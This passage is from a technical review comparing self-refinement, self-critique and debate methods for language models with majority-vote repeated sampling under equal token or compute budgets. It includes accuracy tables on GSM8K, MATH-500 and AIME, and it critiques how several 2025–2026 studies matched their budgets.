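- **Plan-and-Solve:** a greedy pass with an instruction to make a plan first.
- **Self-Refine:** a draft and three rounds of critique and revision, for seven calls.
- **Reflexion:** the model judges its own answer and, if it replies "incorrect", writes a reflection and tries again, up to three times.
- **Forced Reflexion:** Mirzaei's own variant, which skips the judgement and always makes three retries.
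- **Best-of-N:** the model writes eight solutions and then picks the one it considers most likely to be right.
- **Debate:** three copies, two rounds and a final vote.

Cost was the number of tokens the model generated for a question over all calls, including critiques, reflections and verdicts. Mirzaei then needed to know how accurate repeated sampling would be at any given cost. Running it separately for every number of samples would have been expensive, so the study built the whole curve from one stored pool:

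1. For each question, generate 16 independent chains of thought at temperature 0.7 and store the answer and length of each.
2. To simulate a vote among N samples, draw N of the 16 at random, take the most common answer, grade it, and add up the lengths of those N chains.
3. Repeat the draw 200 times and average the results over draws and questions. This gives one accuracy and one cost for that N.
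4. Do the same for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 samples, and join the points with straight lines.

The 16 chains are independent, so a random subset of N behaves like N fresh samples. With the 1.5B model on GSM8K, accuracy rises from 70.1% with one sample (297 tokens) to 80.9% with 16 (4,749 tokens).

Mirzaei measured the average number of tokens each method used and compared its accuracy with the sampling curve's at the same number of tokens. Self-Refine with the 1.5B model used 1,784 tokens per GSM8K question, almost exactly as many as six samples. It scored 72.0%, while six samples and a vote scored 78.3%. Debate used 2,539 tokens, which falls between eight samples (about 2,375) and twelve (about 3,560). Its comparison figure is therefore interpolated linearly, about one seventh of the way from the eight-sample accuracy to the twelve-sample accuracy. Because the true curve flattens as samples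 are added, linear interpolation slightly underestimates it, which gives the methods under test a small advantage.

This is more precise than a shared cap, which still lets methods use very different numbers of tokens. Mirzaei also calculated paired 95% intervals by resampling the questions 10,000 times and applied Holm's correction within each setting (one model on one benchmark). With 150 questions, the study could typically detect differences of 5 or 6 points.

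### The 36 comparisons

Mirzaei tested all seven methods on the two smaller models and four of them on the 7B model, for 36 comparisons in total. The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of repeated sampling at the same cost, in points. Bold marks differences that remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons within their setting, and a dagger marks those that also remain significant after correction across all 36.

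| Method | 1.5B GSM8K | 1.5B MATH-500 | 3B GSM8K | 3B MATH-500 | 7B GSM8K | 7B MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single greedy pass | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | **−4.7** | −5.1 | **−3.6** | **−6.3** |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Forced Reflexion | −5.0 | **−9.0** | **−5.3** | −4.2 | **−5.5** | **−10.1**† |
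| Best-of-N | **−7.7** | **−8.1** | −4.9 | **−14.1**† | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

No method was reliably better than repeated sampling, and ten results were reliably worse. The count of six that remains in parts of the paper leaves out the 7B runs. All ten results involve Self-Refine, forced Reflexion or Best-of-N, in which the model assesses or rewrites its own output. These three methods did worse than repeated sampling in all 18 of their comparisons, though Mirzaei grouped them this way only after seeing the results.

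The study's second grouping, chosen in advance, consisted of methods that make repeated passes over their own work (Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and debate). These methods lost all 16 of their comparisons. Comparisons within a setting share the same questions and pool of samples, so the 16 losses are weaker evidence than 16 independent losses would be. Counting each setting once gives six losses out of six, which would happen 1.6% of the time if wins and losses were equally likely.

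The other 26 comparisons don't show that the methods were equal to repeated sampling. For example, debate's 5.2-point loss on GSM8K at 1.5B has an interval from −10.0 to −0.7 points and stops being significant only after the correction for multiple tests. The intervals also reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Mirzaei ran each method that uses random sampling only once, so they leave out variation between runs.

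### What Self-Refine gave up

Self-Refine does not seem to have lost because revision spoiled right answers. In five of the six settings, its revised answers scored exactly the same as a single greedy pass, which is close to its first draft.

| Setting | Single greedy pass | Self-Refine | Repeated sampling at Self-Refine's cost | Samples that cost would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% | 6.0 |
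| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% | 6.4 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% | 4.8 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% | 4.9 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 4.8 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% | 4.9 |

Self-Refine got as many questions right as its first answers did in five comparisons, and four fewer with the 3B model on MATH-500. Revision probably rarely changed an answer, since it is less likely to have fixed and spoiled equal numbers of answers in all five ties. Most of Self-Refine's deficit against repeated sampling therefore comes from using about five or six samples' worth of tokens on revisions that didn't improve its score, instead of on more samples.

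Refinement's deficit against repeated sampling with the same number of tokens is a reason not to spend a fixed budget on refinement, but it is weaker evidence that reviewing an answer does harm. Forced Reflexion did worse than the greedy pass in five settings, by up to 4 points, so some of its losses probably came from revision making answers worse. Even in one of those settings, 7B on MATH-500, about two thirds of the 10.1-point deficit comes from missing the gains of repeated sampling.

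Temperature can't explain why the revising methods lost to repeated sampling in all six settings. The revising methods ran at temperature 0 and repeated sampling at 0.7. The first row of the table of 36 comparisons shows the effect of this difference, because a greedy pass and a single sample use almost the same number of tokens. The greedy pass did better in three settings, which gave the revising methods a better start there, and slightly worse in the other three. Only its 5.7-point lead at 3B on MATH-500 had an interval that excluded zero.

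### Judging against counting on the same eight samples

Best-of-N allows a cleaner test because the model writes eight solutions before it judges them. Mirzaei selected the most common answer from the same eight solutions, so the two methods differ only in the selection step.

| Setting | Model picks | Most common answer | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 | −13.3 to −3.3 |
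| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 | −17.3 to −6.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 | −10.7 to −0.7 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 | −24.0 to −11.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 | −5.3 to +0.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 | −4.7 to +2.0 |

At 1.5B and 3B, the model's picks scored about the same as a sample taken at random. A single sample from the 3B model averaged 84.4% on GSM8K and 55.7% on MATH-500, both slightly higher than its picks scored. Part of the problem was a bias towards the first solution listed, which the 1.5B model chose about three quarters of the time.

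The gap between the model's selection and majority voting nearly closed at 7B, mainly because the model agreed with the majority more often. On GSM8K, it disagreed with the majority on 30 of 150 questions at 1.5B, 17 at 3B and 8 at 7B. Mirzaei argues that model selection isn't on course to overtake majority voting, because the model was still usually wrong when it disagreed with the majority. But the 7B evidence for this is weak. Across both benchmarks, exactly one of the two methods was right on only 11 questions, and the model was right on three of them. If each method were equally likely to be right on these questions, the model would get three or fewer about 11% of the time.

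An error in the study's analysis code shows how easily such a comparison can go wrong. The code at first scored Best-of-N by majority vote, because it treated any stored list of answers that way, and Best-of-N appeared to match or slightly beat the baseline. Mirzaei noticed the error only because the Best-of-N score equalled the majority-vote score to the decimal place.

For Best-of-N, 151 requests failed because the eight solutions together were too long for the server's settings. The failures were concentrated on hard questions, which have long solutions. In one setting, the single greedy pass scored 67.9% on the 78 questions that didn't fail and 47.3% on all 150. Mirzaei reran the missing questions because leaving them out would have given Best-of-N an easier test than the other methods.

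### How often Reflexion retried

Standard Reflexion never reached its reflection step with the 1.5B model, because the model marked its first answer correct on all 150 GSM8K questions and all 150 MATH-500 questions. The procedure therefore amounted to a single pass plus a short verdict, although it looks like one of the better methods in the table of 36 comparisons. On GSM8K, it scored 74.0%, the same as debate, with about an eighth of the tokens.

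| Setting | Stopped after the first answer | Average retries (maximum 3) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 100% | 0.00 | 323 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 100% | 0.00 | 608 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 77% | 0.60 | 712 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 31% | 1.82 | 2,592 |

Forcing the 1.5B model to retry lowered its GSM8K score to 71.3%. Without the record of retries, a reader would have credited reflection with a result it did not contribute to. Mirzaei recommends that any study of an adaptive method, meaning one that determines when to act, report how often the method acted. This rate can depend on the wording of the judging prompt as well as on the model, so researchers have to measure it in each experiment.

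The 1.5B result also gives a rough idea of the noise. Reflexion without any retries should give the same answers as the greedy pass, yet the two scored 74.0% and 72.0%. The cause is unclear, but two nearly identical procedures can evidently differ by 2 points on this test.

Larger models can also miss their own errors. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a yes-or-no verdict on its own answers. On GSM8K, it approved 99.2% of the right answers but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones. It rejected 2.9% of the wrong answers on HotpotQA and 46.1% on the harder MATH benchmark. Its verdicts on GSM8K were right 93.7% of the time, but approving every answer would have scored nearly as well, since these rates imply that about 93% of the answers were right to begin with.

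### Tokens, time and money

"Equal cost" can mean several things. Wang and colleagues describe three units: the number of model calls, which is easy to plan in advance, the total number of tokens read and written, and money. They calculate the last as follows:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The choice of budget unit matters when assessing studies that report better results from refinement, because methods matched on samples or calls can use very different numbers of tokens.

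Mirzaei counted only the tokens a model wrote, which favours refinement because it leaves out the drafts and critiques that the model has to reread. With Best-of-N, the model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for each one it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 with repeated sampling. If an input token costs a quarter as much as an output token, reading adds 31–36% to the price of Best-of-N and 6–9% to the price of repeated sampling. When Mirzaei counited input and output tokens equally, Best-of-N's deficit at 3B on MATH-500 grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points. Mirzaei hadn't stored the input for Self-Refine, Reflexion or debate, but all three involve rereading earlier text, so counting input would put them at a disadvantage too.

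Methods that use the same number of tokens can take different amounts of time. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* that research on allocating computation has mostly counted tokens and ignored delay. Independent samples can run at the same time, whereas a critique has to wait for its draft, so repeated sampling should be faster given enough hardware. Refinement can still be faster if it needs far fewer tokens. *CoRefine* (2026), which uses a small trained controller to guide refinement, took 10.4 hours on a set of competition problems, compared with 11.9 hours for a 20-sample vote. Accuracy was almost the same, at 90.0% and 90.6% respectively.

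Two methods with the same token limit can still use different numbers of tokens. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave equal budgets of reasoning tokens to a single model and several multi-agent designs, including debate. The single model was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens. With Google's Gemini 2.5 models, however, the visible reasoning from a single call levelled off well below the requested budget, while designs with several calls produced more. Researchers who report only the requested budget could mistake the effect of this extra computation for a benefit of the design.

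### When voting is a weak rival

Repeated sampling helps only if the right answer is the one the model gives most often. On a question with two possible answers, a vote among nine samples is right 73% of the time if each sample has a 60% chance of being right, but only 27% of the time if that chance is 40%. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that on hard science questions, more samples from small models often strengthened the vote for a wrong answer.

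Voting can also make very small models less accurate. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues tested models with about half a billion and one billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH-500. A vote among five samples replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5% of questions. Voting still raised overall accuracy in seven of eight settings, but lowered it from 12.5% to 9.5% in the eighth.

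Repeated sampling may add little when a model is already strong. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 from 98% to 99.6%, at about 15 times the cost. Loo had another model select the most consistent answer instead of counting votes, so this is only an approximate test of voting. Still, with a baseline of 98%, no selection method could have gained more than 2 points.

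### Larger models and other tasks

Mirzaei's results cover small models and mathematics, with one prompt for each step. The finding that nothing beat repeated sampling also depends on how the grader treats unreadable answers. A limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some MATH-500 solutions before the final answer, and the grader marked these as wrong. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 questions on which every 7B method and sample gave a readable answer, Best-of-N went from 2.4 points below repeated sampling to 2.7 above it, a significant difference. Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. The excluded questions were mostly longer and harder, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

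*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) provides some newer evidence from larger models. Yang, Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied very small models, measured the cost of every call in money. On the 60 hard maths problems in their test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost reasoning model, performed as follows.

| Procedure | Problems solved (of 60) | Cost per problem (US cents) |
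|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 46 | 5.1 |
| One round of critique and revision | 48 | 9.6 |
| Two samples | 47 | 9.8 |
| Three samples, majority vote | 50 | 14.4 |
| Three samples, model picks | 52 | 17.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single pass | 57 | 10.3 |

Revision and two samples cost about the same, and the number of problems they solved differed by one. Two samples are a weak baseline, though, because two different answers tie, and the researchers kept the first answer in a tie. Of the two extra problems revision solved, it corrected an answer in one and supplied a missing answer in the other. The only other model they tested with revision, Qwen3-Next-80B, went from 31 solved problems to 30. These numbers are too small to show whether revision helps larger models.

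The comparison between judging and counting is better supported, because it covers five models. On the same sets of three samples, the models' picks were right in 186 of 292 cases and the majority vote in 182, a difference that could easily be chance. This agrees with Mirzaei's finding that the two methods were about equally accurate at 7B, and there is no sign of the large penalty for judging seen in the smaller models. Leaving out the judging step saved 12–21% of the cost. A single pass by Claude Opus 5.5 solved more problems than any of the Flash procedures and cost less than either of the three-sample ones, so a buyer would also have to consider paying for a stronger model.

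Revision can't be compared with voting on open-ended tasks. Two summaries of the same article will almost never match word for word, so there is no most common answer to count. When Choi and colleagues extended their study to news summaries, they had to compare debate with the best single copy instead. Mirzaei accepts that self-criticism may do better on such tasks, partly because a critique can improve writing in many small ways, and partly because the simplest alternative is to pick one sample arbitrarily.

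## Equal samples or equal compute: studies that report a win for refinement

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 report that refinement beats repeated sampling or a long single pass, sometimes by more than 20 points. Most of them give the two procedures equal amounts of some resource, but the resource differs between studies. Besides calls and tokens, a study can match samples (the number of first drafts) or compute (the number of arithmetic operations, which depends on both the number of tokens and the size of the model). Two procedures can use the same number of samples even when one uses more than 30 times as much compute as the other.

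### Eight drafts and four rounds of revision

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) combined refinement with voting:

1. The model writes eight independent solutions to a problem.
2. It continues or rewrites each solution, critiques the result, and then writes a corrected version in light of the critique.
3. It repeats the second step three more times, each time starting from the latest corrected version.
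4. The most common of the eight final answers wins.

One model does all of this, without extra training or answer labels. The researchers compared refinement with a vote among eight unrevised solutions, using four models and five maths benchmarks. Refinement won 18 of the 20 comparisons, tied one and lost one. The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH-500 and on OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems.

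| Model | MATH-500, single pass | MATH-500, vote | MATH-500, refined | OlympiadBench, vote | OlympiadBench, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 26.2 | 29.4 | 58.0 | 12.5 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 39.5 | 47.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 56.8 | 59.2 | 65.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4 | 49.8 | 56.2 | 20.0 | 22.5 |

The 1.5B model's gain on MATH-500 was by far the largest, at 28.6 points, while the 7B model gained 2.6 points, or 13 questions. Two of the other benchmarks, taken from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), have only 30 problems each, and no difference on them exceeded three problems. Ministral's refined MATH-500 score, published as 65.78%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 500, so that run may have left out some questions.

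### One comparison in three units

The vote takes 8 calls per question. Refinement takes 8 for the drafts and 8 × 4 × 3 for the revisions, or 104 in total. Bilal and colleagues also estimated compute, using the usual approximation that each token costs about two operations per model parameter:

compute = 2 × parameters × (tokens read + tokens written), summed over all calls

They published the differences in compute between methods, in TFLOPs (trillions of operations). If a single pass uses one eighth as much compute as the eight-sample vote, those differences imply the following totals.

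| Unit | Eight-sample vote | Refinement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Model calls | 8 | 104 | 13 |
| Compute, Qwen2.5-1.5B (TFLOPs) | 22 | 750 | 34 |
| Compute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (TFLOPs) | 531 | 3,156 | 6 |

The two compute ratios differ so much because the calls differ in length. With the 1.5B model, an average revision call used nearly three times the compute of a first draft, while with the 7B model it used less than half. Counting calls would therefore have understated the compute used for revision with the 1.5B model and overstated it with the 7B model.

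Bilal and colleagues state that their main comparison fixes the number of samples and not the compute. To account for the cost, they calculate a gain per unit of extra compute:

gain per 1,000 TFLOPs = 1,000 × (refined accuracy − baseline accuracy) ÷ (refined compute − baseline compute)

Compared with the vote, the 1.5B model gained an average of 12.46 points over the five benchmarks for 728 extra TFLOPs, or 17.1 points per 1,000 TFLOPs. They acknowledge that this isn't an equal-budget test either. The same compute would have been enough for a vote among roughly 270 samples, and the formula doesn't account for how accurate that vote would have been. The ratio would be 17.1 whether the larger vote had gained 5 points, which would make refinement the better use of the compute, or 15, which would make it the worse.

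The ratio also depends on the starting point. For Ministral-8B, the same formula gives 21.5 for the step from a single pass to an eight-sample vote and 3.4 for the step from the vote to refinement. The step to voting has the higher ratio for every model except Qwen2.5-1.5B, or three of the four. This comparison isn't fair either, because the first few samples usually bring most of the gain from voting. Small models also have an advantage on this measure because each of their tokens takes less compute.

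### Whether more samples would have helped

Bilal and colleagues give two reasons to expect little from a larger vote. The first is that new samples mostly repeat old reasoning. They grouped solutions to AIME 2024 problems by how similar their text was, and the average number of groups rose only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32. But a vote counts final answers, which can differ even when the solutions read alike. Repetition also doesn't hurt a vote if the repeated answer is correct.

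Their second reason builds on Liu and colleagues' argument about random slips, to which every sample is exposed. The language model's intended answer is right with probability λ, and with probability h it slips to one of the other k − 1 possible answers. The accuracy of one sample is then

λ(1 − h) + h(1 − λ) ÷ (k − 1)

With λ at 80%, h at 20% and five possible answers, a single sample is right 65% of the time, a loss of 15 points. The paper's conclusion that sampling more widely doesn't remove this loss is correct for a single sample, but a vote can remove it if the slips are independent. In this example, if the intended answer to a question stays the same from sample to sample, it wins an eight-sample vote more than 99% of the time, and accuracy returns to almost 80%. Voting can't repair errors that most of the samples share, so a critique would have to fix those errors to improve on voting.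 But the critique comes from the same model, so it may well share them.

### The contribution of the critique

Bilal and colleagues tested the critique separately by removing it and giving the corrector only the solution. The 1.5B model scored 55.6% on MATH-500 without the critique, compared with 58.0% for the full procedure. Across two models and five benchmarks, the full procedure scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other. The researchers interpret this as evidence that critique helps "rather than merely increasing the token budget".

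The experiment can't support that reading, because removing the critique also cuts the number of calls from 104 to 72. A better control would have been six rounds of continuing and correcting without a critique, which also takes 104 calls (8 + 8 × 6 × 2). The extra rounds might not have helped. On the AMC competition problems, the 1.5B model scored 32.5% with four rounds and 27.5% with five, though that is a difference of only two questions.

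In the same experiment, the 1.5B model gained 28.6 points over the vote on MATH-500 with a critique and 26.2 points without one, so most of the gain did not depend on the critique.

Individual corrections were also unreliable. For some models and rounds, the corrector made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The researchers argue that the final vote filters out these isolated mistakes, which is plausible. Their worked example of a successful critique is less persuasive. The answer to the example, a geometry problem, is 28°, and the model already had 28° before the critique that supposedly corrected it. That critique proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle negative. In another of the eight solutions to this problem, the model had the right answer after the third round but no longer had it after the fourth.

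### A starting score of 26%

In Mirzaei's cost-matched study, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model scored 47.3% on MATH-500 in a single greedy pass and 58.0% with an eight-sample vote. Bilal and colleagues' comparable model started from 26.2% and 29.4%, and reached the same 58.0% through refinement only after 104 calls.

The two studies may not have used the same version of the model. Bilal and colleagues specify the instruction-tuned version of their 7B model but call the small one Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could mean the base version, which isn't trained to follow instructions. Mirzaei used 150 of the 500 questions, and the prompts and length limits probably differed. The comparison is still a good reason to doubt the first drafts, but because of these differences it can't show that refinement was useless.

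Answer extraction may have failed on many of the first drafts, and four rounds of rewriting may have given the model more chances to write an answer the grader could extract. This would fit both the large gain without a critique and the result of another baseline, in which a separate scoring model picked the best of the eight drafts and reached only 29.6%. Even a correct draft gets no credit if the grader can't extract its answer. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the drafts may just have been wrong.

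### Equal caps on each step

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, did set a token budget. They compared parallel voting with a sequence in which the model repeatedly reviews and continues its earlier work. Both procedures got three, six or nine steps of up to 4,096 tokens each, and both combined the answers from all the steps in a vote that gave confident answers more weight. Neither needed training. Across five open models and three benchmarks, the sequential procedure won 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where, with six steps, the sequential procedure scored 76.7% and parallel voting scored 30.0%.

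That is a difference of 14 problems out of 30, far too large to be noise even in a single run. The likely cause is the cap, which requires each of the six parallel chains to finish within 4,096 tokens. The sequential procedure has the same total of 24,576 tokens but can use them all on one solution, because each step picks up where the last one stopped. A parallel chain that runs out of tokens before it gives an answer drops out of the vote.

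*Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (Jin, Tanno and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how many tokens these problems need. It reports that the much smaller Qwen3-32B solved 70.7% of the AIME 2025 problems in a single pass with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The results across benchmarks also suggest that AIME problems need many tokens. At six steps, the sequential procedure led by an average of 22 points on the AIME sets but only 4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Later steps also gave better answers than earlier ones, which would happen whether the model was correcting its errors or only just finishing its solutions.

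The budget also leaves out the compute used for rereading. If every step uses its full allowance and all the earlier text stays in context, the model rereads 61,440 tokens over six steps, in addition to writing 24,576.

In a smaller test with Qwen3-30B on GPQA-Diamond, Sharma and Chopra forced both procedures to use their full budgets, which ranged from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. The sequential procedure led by 6.6 to 8.9 points. This is better evidence because it matches the tokens written and not just the limit. However, each parallel chain still had only a share of those tokens. A test that let every chain finish and then matched total tokens would show whether reviewing earlier work helps beyond giving the model room to complete it.

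### Tokens on the longest path

*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) is clearer about what it matches, because it separates two budgets. (Its first author is Lovish Madaan, not the Aman Madaan of Self-Refine.) The sequential budget counts only the tokens on the path that leads to the final answer, as a rough measure of waiting time. The total budget counts the tokens in every call, including discarded drafts.

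In the paper's main method, Parallel-Distill-Refine, the model writes several drafts at once, condenses them into a short summary or selects a few, and uses the result to write the next set of drafts. The last round produces a single answer. In sequential refinement, a simpler method, the model revises one solution repeatedly. Neither method needs a trained component, although the researchers trained an 8B model for the parallel method in a separate experiment.

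With a sequential budget of 49,000 tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% on AIME 2024 in one long pass, 81.5% with sequential refinement and 86.7% with Parallel-Distill-Refine. Parallel-Distill-Refine used many more tokens in total, because its discarded drafts don't count towards this budget. Sequential refinement discards nothing, so its 4.6-point gain comes from a fairer comparison. But the researchers could control only the maximum length of o3-mini's output, and a single pass may stop well before its limit.

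When Madaan and colleagues counted all tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, sequential refinement gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used. In one comparison on AIME 2024, Parallel-Distill-Refine and sequential refinement each used 442,000 tokens in total and had nearly the same accuracy, at 90.6% and 90.4%. Parallel-Distill-Refine took less time because its longest sequential path was only 172,000 tokens.

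The researchers also tried adding an explicit error analysis before each revision. This raised o3-mini's scores by 1.3 points on AIME 2024 and 4.8 on AIME 2025, while Gemini's fell by 1.0 on AIME 2024 and rose by 0.4 on AIME 2025. The quality of the drafts had a more consistent effect. Accuracy dropped sharply when only wrong drafts were passed to the next round, so neither model could reliably detect that all the drafts were wrong.

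The main baseline throughout is one long pass, so these results don't show whether a vote among several long passes would have done as well with the same total compute.

### Fewer tokens than a 20-sample vote

The best evidence for refinement with measured token use comes from CoRefine, Jin and colleagues' method. After each attempt, a small controller uses the model's confidence in its tokens throughout the solution to choose between accepting the answer, asking the model to recheck its reasoning, and asking for a different approach. A variant called CoRefine Tree starts with several parallel attempts, branches new attempts from the unpromising ones, and ends with a vote.

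The table gives total tokens in millions and average accuracy over four sets of 30 competition problems.

| Model | 20-sample vote | CoRefine | CoRefine Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 70.9 (85.3%) | 19.0 (86.2%) | 22.8 (88.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.7 (80.2%) | 8.4 (80.9%) | 13.2 (82.7%) |
| PaCoRe-8B | 118.0 (86.2%) | 70.9 (85.2%) | 19.7 (88.5%) |

CoRefine was about as accurate as the vote and used 40% to 84% fewer tokens, but results varied by benchmark. It gained 8.7 points with DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, the hardest set, and lost 4 to 5 points on BRUMO 2025 with every model.

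Jin and colleagues describe these as similar compute budgets, but they are far from equal, which makes the saving hard to interpret. CoRefine used about as many tokens as 5 samples with DeepSeek-8B, 3 with Qwen3-32B and 12 with PaCoRe-8B. The natural comparison is a vote over that many samples, which might have come close to the 20-sample score. Voting had stopped improving by 20 samples, averaging 83.9% over the 12 settings compared with 83.7% for 512 samples, so any method that used less compute would look efficient next to it.

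The plateau strengthens the case for CoRefine Tree, however, because a larger vote apparently wouldn't have matched its 86.5% average. Much of this lead may come from using confidence rather than from revision. DeepConf, which filters 20 samples by confidence and then takes a vote, averaged 85.5% without refinement. DeepConf needed several times as many tokens as CoRefine Tree, so the clearest advantage of refinement here is lower token use.

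Unlike self-correction by prompting alone, CoRefine uses a trained controller. Jin and colleagues trained it on solutions marked right or wrong, taken from 30% of the problems in the same four benchmarks. They say they reserved the other 70% for evaluation, but they describe the accuracy results as covering all 30 problems per benchmark. The overlap between training and test problems may not matter much, because the controller sees only 16 numbers summarising confidence. Also, when they trained it on one competition and tested it on the others, it chose the right action 94.6% of the time, compared with 95.4% on the competition it was trained on.

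### Redirecting an unfinished solution

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, matched the number of generations. Their method, UpTurn, starts with 16 solutions. A small trained classifier, the gate, flags those that are probably wrong, and a second trained component picks where to cut each flagged solution. The model keeps the text before the cut, receives the new user message "Resolve this concisely." and writes a new ending. They compared this with 32 independent solutions, so each procedure uses at most 32 generations per question.

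Averaged over four models and six maths benchmarks, accuracy was 37.1% for the baseline of independent solutions and 55.3% for UpTurn. These figures average over every solution in the pool, so they don't reflect the benefit the baseline gets from having 32 attempts. A fairer test uses the gate to choose one answer from each pool. At this budget, UpTurn wins that test by 11 points, with 63.0% against 52.0%. It also used fewer tokens, writing about 157,000 per question on AIME 2024 with Qwen3-4B, against 246,000 for the baseline.

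However, each solution was limited to 8,192 tokens, and the baseline's solutions in that AIME test averaged about 7,670, so most of them must have reached the limit or come close to it. Because a solution without a readable answer counts as wrong, an instruction to be concise helps a model simply by getting it to finish in time, whether or not it has made an error. Even an empty user message raised accuracy on all three models tested this way, so part of the gain did not require an instruction.

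They also varied how much text a method could generate when it redid a flagged solution. Reflexion, AlphaOne and CyclicReflex all start the solution again. AlphaOne and CyclicReflex also encourage words such as "wait" in the model's reasoning. The table shows average accuracy in percent for three models.

| Method | Up to 8,192 new tokens | Up to 16,384 new tokens | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
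| Reflexion | 43.6 | 55.3 | 11.7 |
| AlphaOne | 32.6 | 55.0 | 22.4 |
| CyclicReflex | 35.7 | 57.2 | 21.5 |
| UpTurn | 59.8 | 62.2 | 2.4 |

Doubling the length limit helped AlphaOne and CyclicReflex almost twice as much as Reflexion, although Jeon and colleagues write that it helped Reflexion the most. Reflexion did gain far more than UpTurn. All three methods that start again from the problem improved by more than 10 points. UpTurn's lead over the best of them shrank from 16.2 points to 4.9, so most of its original lead depended on the length limit.

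The comparison with independent solutions changed in the same way when the researchers raised the token limit for both procedures. At 16,384 tokens per solution, UpTurn led in average accuracy by about 5 points on the two Qwen3 models. At 24,576 tokens, the independent solutions did as well or slightly better. On the third model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, UpTurn still led by 7 points. For that model, the inserted message also came with an empty reasoning block, which prompts the model to skip its long deliberation and write a solution directly.

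## Answer format: when revision only makes the answer readable

When a model reaches its length limit before it states a final answer, the grader marks the question wrong. Revision gives the model a new token allowance, so it can gain a point by stating an answer it had already reached. It can also lose a point if its first answer was correct but the revision is cut off.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how much of the apparent effect of revision comes from such format changes, after finding the problem in their own data. Their first prompts told the model to end with four hash signs and a placeholder in angle brackets, and models sometimes copied the placeholder instead of filling it in. Their review prompt invited the model to work through the whole problem again, so it often reached the token limit before writing the last line. When the extraction program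 for multiple-choice questions found no marked answer, it could fall back on any letter that stood alone in the text, so it sometimes graded a letter the model had never chosen.

The researchers repaired the program, raised the token limits and wrote new prompts, which showed a worked example of the last line and asked for only a brief check. They then tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and Google's Gemma-4-12B with these changes. Each model reviewed its answers up to twice at temperature zero, without access to labels, and stopped early if its answer stayed the same. The main experiment has 29 settings (one model on one benchmark), four of which vary only the wording of the review.

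### An exact split of the gain

For any question, the grader can read both answers, only the draft, only the revision, or neither. Because an unreadable answer always scores zero, the change in accuracy splits exactly:

total change = content change + answers that became readable and right − right answers that became unreadable

Each term is a share of all the questions. The content change is the number of repaired answers minus the number of broken ones, counting only questions where both answers were readable. Questions with two unreadable answers score zero both times, so they add nothing to the change in score.

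Revision raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on 400 MMLU questions by 14.5 points, or 58 questions. The grader could not read 79 of the first drafts, and 55 of those questions had a readable right answer after revision, which accounts for 13.75 points. Where both the first and revised answers were readable, revision fixed three more than it broke, adding 0.75 points. No right answer became unreadable, so the total gain is 3 + 55 − 0 = 58 questions. The table gives rounded point values for this and other settings.

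| Setting | Total change | Content change | Became readable and right | Right, became unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, MMLU | +14.5 | +0.8 | 13.8 | 0 |
| 4B, MMLU | +10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 |
| 9B, MATH | +10.3 | 0 | 10.3 | 0 |
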